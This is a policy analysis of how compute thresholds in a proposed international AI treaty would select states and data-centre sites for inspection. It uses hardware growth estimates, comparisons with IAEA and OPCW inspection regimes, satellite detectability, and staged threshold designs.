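Military machines would be harder to include, since the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Inspectors would almost certainly need the French government's permission to visit EXA1-HE, France's military supercomputer, even if the EU had signed an inspection agreement.

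## How the list of states changes over time

A fixed treaty threshold would reach more states each year, because companies and governments keep buying chips and each generation is faster than the last. Better algorithms also let developers get the same capability from fewer chips, which gives governments a reason to lower the threshold, and that would add more states.

### How fast the hardware is growing

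In early January 2026, Epoch estimated the world's stock of AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that customers had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025. The increase is smaller than it looks because the January figure probably left out the last quarter of 2025. Epoch's estimate for the end of September 2025 is 16 million.

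The computing power sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Customers bought about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that growth rate they bought another 19 million in the next three quarters, which brings the total to about 39 million by the end of September 2026. (The total would be about 32 million if the 20 million were the figure for March 2026, but Epoch's May article gives the earlier date.)

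If the same growth continues, the total will reach about 120 million by the end of 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in April 2025, predicted 100 million by then. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, from a similar project about Europe, predicts that growth measured in power will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of machines that print the finest circuits.

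A shortage of chips is unlikely to be the reason most states stay off the list. Countries other than the United States and China received about 12% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. If that share holds and growth continues, they will receive about 9 million H100-equivalents during 2027, enough for 90 sites of 100,000 each. But much of it will go to a few very large sites.

The largest sites are growing faster than the total. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Epoch AI found in September that the record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months. At these rates, computing power at the record site grows 3.3-fold a year and electrical power 2.3-fold, so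 each megawatt there provides about 1.4 times as much computing as a year earlier.

### What the same money buys

Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. The $500,000 that bought sixteen H100s in 2025 would buy about 27 H100-equivalents in 2027, so a buyer with a constant budget would go from just below the lowest proposed threshold to well above it.

The effect is larger for countries whose biggest machine is a public supercomputer. Spain's MareNostrum 5 opened in November 2023 with about 4,500 H100-equivalents. A replacement bought for the same money five years later would have nearly 17,000. The largest confirmed machines in Japan and the United Kingdom date from 2025, and if either country spent the same amount again two or three years later, its new machine would pass 10,000.

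Some of the growth in computing power comes from faster chips. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Epoch AI.

A state can also leave the list when it closes an old machine. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its world totals. Epoch thinks the effect on the total is small, but retirements could matter for a state with only one large cluster.

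### Which states would join by the end of 2027

Epoch's site-by-site table from June 2026 lists three working sites that change the current count of states. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in northern China has had about 130,000 H100-equivalents since January, which puts China above 100,000. Oracle's site at Batam in Indonesia has 84,000, and a site that Microsoft uses at Sines in Portugal has 32,000. These sites raise the number of confirmed states from two to three at a threshold of 100,000 and from five to seven at 10,000.

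Batam had 40,000 H100-equivalents in May 2025, so Indonesia had been above 10,000 for at least a year before that table appeared. Some states will join the list in the next few years because somebody finds a site that has been running for a while.

The table below separates sites that Epoch follows, using satellite images and permits, from projects that companies or governments have only announced. The figures for announced projects come from Europe 2031.

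| State | Site or projects | Stage | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE | under construction | 250,000 H100-equivalents due December 2026, 2 million by January 2028 |
| Portugal | Sines | first phase working | 32,000 now, 470,000 due September 2027 |
| Malaysia | Nusajaya | working | 280,000 in April 2026, 490,000 due October 2026 |
| India | three projects | announced | 5 GW |
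| South Korea | two projects | announced | 4 GW |
| Canada | two projects | announced | 3.6 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | three projects | announced | 3.5 GW |
| Brazil | two projects | announced | 2.5 GW |
| France | gigawatt-scale projects | announced | at least 1 GW |
| Norway | large site by 2031 | announced | more than 500 MW |

A state can pass a threshold before a project it hosts is finished. With chips like those in Colossus 2, a site needs about 85 MW to hold 100,000 H100-equivalents and less than 9 MW to hold 10,000. A 1 GW campus that opened only a tenth of its planned capacity would still pass both, so the risk is that a project never opens its first building.

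Epoch's June table had no sites in India, France or the Nordic countries, but it probably missed some Nordic sites. Europe 2031 lists European AI data centres of at least 10 MW, expects them to total about 2 GW by the end of 2026, and says that most of Europe's AI compute is in the Nordics today. That could hardly be true unless at least one Nordic state had more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. Norway and Finland are the most likely, since both have large but unconfirmed clusters on Epoch's older list. Europe 2031 expects France to have 37% of Europe's AI compute by 2031, assuming that companies build most of what they have announced.

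Three states are already above a threshold of 100,000, and the UAE and Portugal bring the total to five by the end of 2027. Indonesia needs to expand Batam by only a fifth to cross the threshold. Announced projects could also add Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada, Brazil, France, Norway and the United Kingdom, for a maximum of about 14, though seven or eight seems more likely.

At the 10,000 threshold, the seven working states and the UAE make eight. Eight more candidates are Norway, Finland, Saudi Arabia, India, Taiwan, Italy, France and the United Kingdom. All except Norway had projects due by the end of 2026, which would open in time even if a year late. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil could bring the total to 20. A reasonable guess is about 15, but this is only a judgement about how many announced projects will be built.

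### Sites that open late

In June, Epoch expected six American sites to have at least 740,000 H100-equivalents by the end of November. According to its database at that date, four of them were about as large as projected or larger: Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene, New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta. Colossus 2 was well above the 1.1 million projected for July.

The other two fell short. Epoch AI had expected Meta's Prometheus site to reach 1 million by 1 October, but still estimated it at 770,000 two months later. Epoch had also expected a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to go from nothing to 990,000 by mid-November, but at the end of that month it was not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 769,000. Epoch may have revised some estimates in the meantime, which could explain part of the shortfall.

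Delays abroad are harder to confirm. The Nebius expansion in Finland and the Yotta cluster in India were both due in 2025. Neither site was in Epoch's table in June 2026, which could mean that they were late or that Epoch hadn't looked at them yet.

A delay matters more for a project due close to the end of 2027. The first phase of Stargate UAE would have to be more than a year late to miss that date, while the Portuguese expansion would miss it if it were four months late.

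### Fewer operations for the same capability

Scher and colleagues point out that if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling about threefold a year, a regime must cut its threshold threefold each year to keep supervising the same capabilities.

Starting from 10,000 H100-equivalents, the threshold would be about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 370 after three. The table applies those levels to today's confirmed sites, as if nobody built anything new:

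| Years of cuts | Threshold | Confirmed states above it | States added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 7 | |
| 1 | 3,333 | 12 | Japan, United Kingdom, Spain, Italy, India |
| 2 | 1,111 | 16 | Finland, France, Denmark, United Arab Emirates |
| 3 | 370 | 21 | Israel, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, South Korea |

Three years of better algorithms would therefore triple the number of states on the confirmed list, even with no new hardware. The last row is also the least complete, because few owners publish the size of clusters with a few hundred chips.

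A threshold of 100,000 would fall to about 3,700 in the same time, and the number of confirmed states it reaches would rise from three to twelve. The lowest proposed threshold, sixteen H100-equivalents, would fall to about five after one year and to less than one chip after three. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

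The threefold rate is a historical average, and the future rate may differ. If the need for compute only halved each year, the 10,000 threshold would fall to 1,250 after three years and reach 16 confirmed states. If the need fell fivefold each year, the threshold would be 80 after three years. The confirmed list would still have 21 states, but only because so little public information exists about clusters that small.

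Progress can also come in jumps. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another jump of that size would justify cutting a threshold of 10,000 to about 1,400, which would take the list from seven states to 15 at once. Scher and colleagues worry more about jumps than about steady progress because jumps might come with little warning.

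Training-run triggers would also reach more states over time. Dividing a 10^25 FLOP trigger by three each year for three years would lower it to 3.7 × 10^23 and raise the number of states with a documented model above it from four to at least nine. Even an unchanged trigger would add states. The compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a developer that always uses a hundredth as much as the leaders passes any given level a little under three years after they do. Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, so on that trend such developers would pass it around the end of 2027.

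### Fixed, revised and relative thresholds

Governments could set a permanent threshold in the treaty, let a treaty body revise it, or define it as a share of the world's largest cluster. The table compares these options, starting near 10,000 H100-equivalents. It counts only working sites and the two expansions in the UAE and Portugal, so announced projects could add states to every row.

| Design | Threshold now | States now | Threshold at end of 2027 | States at end of 2027 |
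|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10,000 | 10,000 | 7 | 10,000 | at least 8 |
| Cut by three each year | 10,000 | 7 | about 3,300 | at least 13 |
| 1% of the largest site | 14,750 | 6 | about 37,000 | at least 6 |

With a fixed threshold, a government knows years in advance which of its sites will come under inspection, and it can't accuse a treaty body of moving the threshold to catch it. But if the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, a cluster of 9,999 H100-equivalents in three years' time could train a model that takes about 270,000 today, and inspectors would have no right to see it. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten think a threshold has to fall over time to keep covering dangerous capabilities.

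Scher and colleagues propose banning research into better algorithms to slow the fall in the computing power needed to build a given AI system, although they admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. If the ban worked, a fixed threshold would stay meaningful for longer. Chips would still get cheaper, so more universities and companies would reach the threshold every year.

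The threshold can be revised as the evidence changes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows changes after it takes effect, and the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission amend its 10^25 FLOP threshold as technology develops. The objection is that the United States and China would decide, as the only initial members of the draft's executive council. A single cut from 10,000 to 3,300 would bring in Japan, the United Kingdom, Spain, Italy and India, none of which would have a vote on it.

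Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection gets much harder below 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the first annual cut to the threshold would already require inspectors to supervise sites they might not be able to find. A treaty body under pressure from its members might leave the threshold unchanged for that reason.

None of the four proposals that give figures sets its threshold as a share of the largest site's computing power. Such a threshold would keep the list short, because the largest site is growing faster than almost all others. At 1% of Colossus 2, the threshold today would be 14,750 H100-equivalents, which leaves out Switzerland. Epoch projected in June that the largest site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which would raise the threshold to 37,000. By then the UAE would have joined the list, and Germany would have left it without switching off any chips.

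The list depends heavily on the percentage chosen. At 10% of the largest site's computing power, it would today include the United States and Malaysia but not China, since Zhangbei has about 9% of the computing power of Colossus 2. A treaty led by the United States and China could hardly use a rule that leaves out China.

A relative threshold also moves in the wrong direction if the concern is what a cluster can do. It would rise about 2.5-fold by the end of 2027, while the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold. A cluster just below the threshold could then train a model that takes roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents to train now, eight times what the rule allowed at the start. And a company that extended its data centre in Tennessee would raise the limit for every other country, whether or not the treaty's members agreed.

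## What inspectors would face with few states or many

The number of buildings matters more to inspectors than the number of states, and the United States alone probably has more large sites than all other states combined. Nobody has a list of the buildings below a certain size.

### How many buildings

The earlier worldwide estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW comes from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale*. It dates from July 2023, before companies installed most of today's AI chips. A 10 MW data centre full of AI chips would hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a 0.1 MW one about 100, but most data centres in the estimate held no AI chips. Pilz and Heim thought that even among the large sites, only a small fraction had a considerable AI cluster.

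About 40% of data centres were shared buildings, where one company supplies the power and cooling and others bring the hardware. Inspectors at such a site might have to deal with dozens of tenants to find the one with AI chips.

No newer worldwide count of sites by size seems to be public. Pilz and Heim put the whole industry's power use at about 45 GW in 2023, and SemiAnalysis's regional figures for the end of 2026 add up to about 111 GW of capacity. Power use is lower than capacity, so the real growth was probably smaller than these figures suggest. If the number of large sites had grown by the ratio of the two figures, there would now be roughly 800 to 3,300 of them. The true number is probably lower, because much of the new power has gone to a few very large campuses.

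The stock of chips limits how many AI sites there can be. The world had about 39 million H100-equivalents at the end of September, and Epoch's 99 sites hold perhaps 18 million of them. The remaining 21 million could fill at most another 210 sites of 100,000 or 2,100 sites of 10,000, so inspectors would have at most about 300 sites to visit at the higher threshold and 2,200 at the lower. The actual number at the lower threshold is surely below 2,200, because many of the remaining chips are in sites much bigger than 10,000 and others are in sites much smaller. If the remaining sites averaged 30,000, which is a guess, there would be about 800 in all.

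If the threshold were sixteen H100-equivalents, inspectors would have no count of sites to start from. Seventeen H100s, just over that threshold, draw about 22 kW, roughly a fifth of the power of the smallest data centre that Pilz and Heim included.

### What existing inspectorates manage in a year

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). To monitor sites between visits, it kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running that year and checked more than 24,000 seals.

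The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) works on a smaller scale. It made 200 inspections of chemical plants in 39 states in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). By 2013, 80 states had declared a total of about 5,400 plants. At 200 inspections a year, inspectors would need about 27 years to visit each of those once, although they visit the most dangerous plants more often.

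Either inspectorate could probably handle visits to the few hundred largest AI sites, but visits may not be enough if inspectors at first need ongoing physical access to the chips. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to NEI Magazine, which is enough to keep one inspector at each of 38 sites every day of the year. Doing the same at Epoch's 99 sites would take about 36,000 days.

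The faster the chips could finish a forbidden training run, the more often inspectors need to look. The table assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues do, and uses their proposed ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

| Site of | Confirmed states | Sites worldwide | Time to train 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3 | at most about 300 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 7 | at most about 2,200, probably several hundred | 28 hours |
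| 1,000 | 20 | unknown, possibly thousands | 12 days |
| 100 | 21 | unknown | 117 days |
| 16 | 26 (33 to 124 in all) | unknown | 2 years |

No schedule of visits could catch a 28-hour run, so large sites need cameras, instruments or resident staff. A site with 100 H100-equivalents needs about three visits a year, and one with 16 needs a visit every two years. But 10,000 of the smallest sites would still take 5,000 visits a year, more than the IAEA makes in total.

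The IAEA already allocates its effort in a similar way. It estimates how long each state would need to produce material for a bomb by each possible route, groups the routes into those taking up to two years, two to five years and longer, and checks the short ones more often. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes this as differentiating between states "without discrimination", since the agency applies the same method to all of them.

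An AI inspectorate would do most of its work in the countries where nuclear inspectors have the fewest rights. The United States and China hold more than four fifths of the world's AI compute, and both are among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, where the IAEA inspects only selected facilities that the governments have offered.

Money also limits inspections. The OPCW used to carry out 241 industry inspections a year and plans 210 for 2026. India objected, arguing that 241 would fit in the same budget. The Director-General has since warned that even 210 may not be feasible because of security conditions, travel costs and restrictions in several member states. Late payments by members also forced the organisation to draw €3 million from its reserves last year.

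### What can be seen from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in a July 2026 paper that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable from outside, chiefly in satellite images, if they are not deliberately concealed. They find that detection gets much harder below that size.

Larger data centres are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW site usually has large cooling towers or chiller plants, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. This equipment is economic only above 5 to 10 MW, so smaller sites use the same kinds of cooling units as hospitals, hotels and offices.

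The evidence for the exact number is thin and comes from one piece of open research, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. When tested, the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number rests on a single analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might find smaller sites.

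The amount of computing that fits under the 10 MW line is also growing. With Nvidia's GB200 racks, a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents already falls in the untested range. A 10 MW hall of those racks holds 15,000, and if computing per megawatt keeps growing about 1.4-fold a year, a hall of the same power will hold about 29,000 in two years. Governments may also have lowered the inspection threshold by then, further widening the gap between the smallest site worth inspecting and the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

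None of this covers a state that actively conceals its computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule one out with full confidence. They put a rough upper bound of a million chips on the largest hidden cluster, because about that many would probably remain without a traceable owner.

Lowering the threshold therefore makes the list of inspected states longer and less complete. With a threshold of 10,000, inspectors can compare a government's declaration with satellite images, and an undeclared site is evidence of a violation. With a threshold of sixteen, the declaration is almost the only list inspectors have. Some omissions would be innocent, since an education ministry may not know which university departments have bought three servers. Inspectors would spend most of their time in states that reported honestly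 and kept good records.

Syria shows how long a false declaration can last. It joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 and declared a weapons programme. Since 2014 the OPCW has raised 26 issues with that declaration, seven of which have been resolved. The OPCW now says more than 100 locations may have been part of the programme, and it has visited 20 of them since March 2025, after the Assad government fell.

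The best answer to this is to track chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips stays workable at any threshold. If it works, inspectors need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement starts. The old stock would also matter less over time. If sales kept growing at the present rate, the 39 million H100-equivalents that existed in September 2026 would be only a third of the world's total by the end of 2027. That would still be enough to train very large models, so the initial search would have to be thorough.

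### How other rules select states by quantity

Governments have used quantities to sort states before, with quite different results.

| Rule | Quantity | Consequence | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA small quantities protocol | below about 1 kg of fissile material, 10 tonnes of natural uranium and similar limits | lighter inspection | 99 of 191 (June 2025) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | more than 200 tonnes of ordinary organic chemicals a year at one plant site | plant open to inspection | over 80 with such industry, 39 inspected in 2025 |
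| Nuclear test ban treaty | at least one power or research reactor in the mid-1990s | state must ratify before the treaty takes effect | 44 |
| US chip-export rule, January 2025 | about 50,000 H100s per country over three years | cap on imports | roughly 120 to 150 capped |

The small quantities protocol is the closest to a possession trigger, but it works in reverse. It suspends most of the detailed inspection rules for states whose holdings of nuclear material are below set limits, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024). The fissile limit weights uranium by its enrichment, much as an H100-equivalent weights chips by their speed. A state must also have no nuclear material in a facility, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols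 with the IAEA*, so a single working research reactor disqualifies it.

The original 1974 version of the IAEA's small quantities protocol also suspended the state's duty to send an initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to verify anything there. The agency therefore couldn't confirm that the state's quantities were small. In 2005 its board called this a weakness and approved a stricter text, but 13 states still had the old one in June 2025, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. A compute treaty that excused small states from reporting as well as from visits would have the same problem.

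Under the chemical rules, plants that make chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are closer to nerve and mustard agents, must be declared once they make 30 tonnes a year and can be inspected once they make 200. For ordinary plants and those making the least restricted listed chemicals, a state receives at most three inspections a year plus a number equal to 5% of its declared sites. The total is capped at 20, even for a state with a thousand such plants.

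These inspections reach the great powers, unlike much of the nuclear system. The United States accepts them, although its implementing law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds. An American government would probably want a similar exception for data centres.

The 1996 test ban treaty can take effect only after 44 listed states ratify it, so each has a veto. The list consists of states that took part in the negotiations that year and had reactors according to the IAEA. Because the list is fixed, it includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had a research reactor, but not the United Arab Emirates, which has run nuclear power plants since 2020. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing. If a compute treaty had required every state above 10,000 H100-equivalents to join before it took effect, Switzerland would have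 had a veto because it was 752 chips above the threshold.

The American export rule set limits by both country and quantity. It exempted 18 allies from its caps, all but barred exports to about two dozen countries including China, and capped each remaining country at 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Press reports put the capped group at about 120 countries, though subtracting the exempt and barred countries from the world's total gives nearer 150. Of today's seven states above 10,000, Malaysia, Indonesia, Switzerland and Portugal were in the capped group. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so the caps were never tested.

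The rule let small buyers each order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those orders did not count against their country's cap. That allowance is about a hundred times the limit of sixteen in the draft by Scher and colleagues, though both measures aimed to keep track of where AI chips went.

### The case for a high line

With a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would deal with the United States, China and Malaysia, and soon with the United Arab Emirates and Portugal. They would have a few hundred sites at most, all big enough for satellites to find unless someone hid them. Fewer than 100 sites hold nearly half of the world's AI compute, so the first inspectors would cover a lot of hardware for their cost. A suspicious government would also get more value from a rule that inspectors can check than from a stricter one without verification.

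The objection to a high hardware threshold is that other states may build right up to it. On the same assumptions as before, a site with 99,000 H100-equivalents could do about 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about 1.5 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. A high threshold therefore would not stop a state outside the inspected group from training a model as large as the largest publicly documented ones.

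Scher and colleagues think the gap would matter within a few years. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause without global enforcement, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough estimates for a halt in AI development, but the same reasoning applies to an agreement that opens only the leaders' sites to inspection. The leaders would also be showing foreign inspectors their most valuable commercial buildings while rivals at 60,000 kept theirs closed.

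Defenders of a high threshold can answer that those rivals could still be detected. Satellites could easily spot a site of 60,000, and a government could ask about it or threaten to cut off its chip supply without a right of entry. A treaty could also pair the high hardware threshold with a training-run trigger, though this would rely on developers to report their runs. States that hold more than four fifths of the hardware would have little reason to complain that most inspections happen there, especially if they wrote the treaty.

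### The case for a low line

A threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents would cover nearly every state with any AI research, so no government could gain much by staying just below it. It would also look less like a rule aimed at two countries and the states that host their computing power. Most importantly, an unmonitored owner would need two years for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, compared with three hours under a threshold high enough to cover only a few states.

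A low threshold would burden people who pose no threat. A physics department with three servers, or a telephone company in a country with no AI developers, would have to either declare its chips and admit inspectors or move the chips elsewhere. Small states would have to set up an office to handle the visits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the threshold falls and more actors become capable of a violation.

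In reply, Scher and colleagues point to remote use of the chips. They also expect a coalition that includes the United States and China to attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions as a last resort. Nearly all states may join, but that doesn't create an inspectorate. The chemical weapons treaty has nearly universal membership, and its members still cut the number of industry inspections.

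A stronger reply is that a low threshold for declaring chips does not require a low threshold for inspections. Under a system like the chemical one, owners could declare everything above sixteen H100-equivalents, and inspectors could visit every site above 10,000 and a random sample of the others. A state with a very small total could have something like the revised small quantities protocol, with few visits but full reporting. The physics department would then fill in a form every year and might never be inspected.

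That compromise removes much of the burden, but inspecting a random sample of declared sites tests only whether owners told the truth about those sites. It can't reveal undeclared ones. Enforcing the low limit therefore depends heavily on tracking chips from the factory. If the records of who bought each chip are good, inspectors can compare them with the declarations and ask about any discrepancies. If the records are poor, a limit of sixteen would bind only those who choose to obey it, while satellites could still help enforce a limit of 10,000.

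### Working down from 100,000

Scher and colleagues propose phasing in their full agreement, since they don't expect governments to adopt it all at once. Monitoring would first cover sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, then those above 10,000, before the limit drops to its final level of sixteen.

The order suits what inspectors can do. They would start with sites that are already widely known, and could develop methods for checking what chips are doing before using them in hundreds of places. Factory tracking could begin for all chips at the same time, so the number of unrecorded chips would stop growing while inspectors were still working in Tennessee and Inner Mongolia. Based on the sites confirmed today, the first stage would involve only three states, and Germany, Switzerland, Indonesia and Portugal would join at the second.

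A problem with a staged plan is that it gives advance notice to everyone below the current threshold. A company planning a cluster of 9,000 would know inspectors were coming eventually, and might build as much as it could before they arrived. The draft's ban on breaking up clusters helps only if somebody knew about the cluster before it was broken up.

Governments that had just paid to lower the threshold from 100,000 to 10,000 might also well decide to stop there. That step adds four confirmed states and perhaps several hundred sites, and the inspectorate would still have fewer sites than the 1,300 or so that the IAEA visits now. Going from 10,000 to sixteen adds dozens of states, most of which host nothing of concern, and an unknown number of sites that satellites can't pick out.
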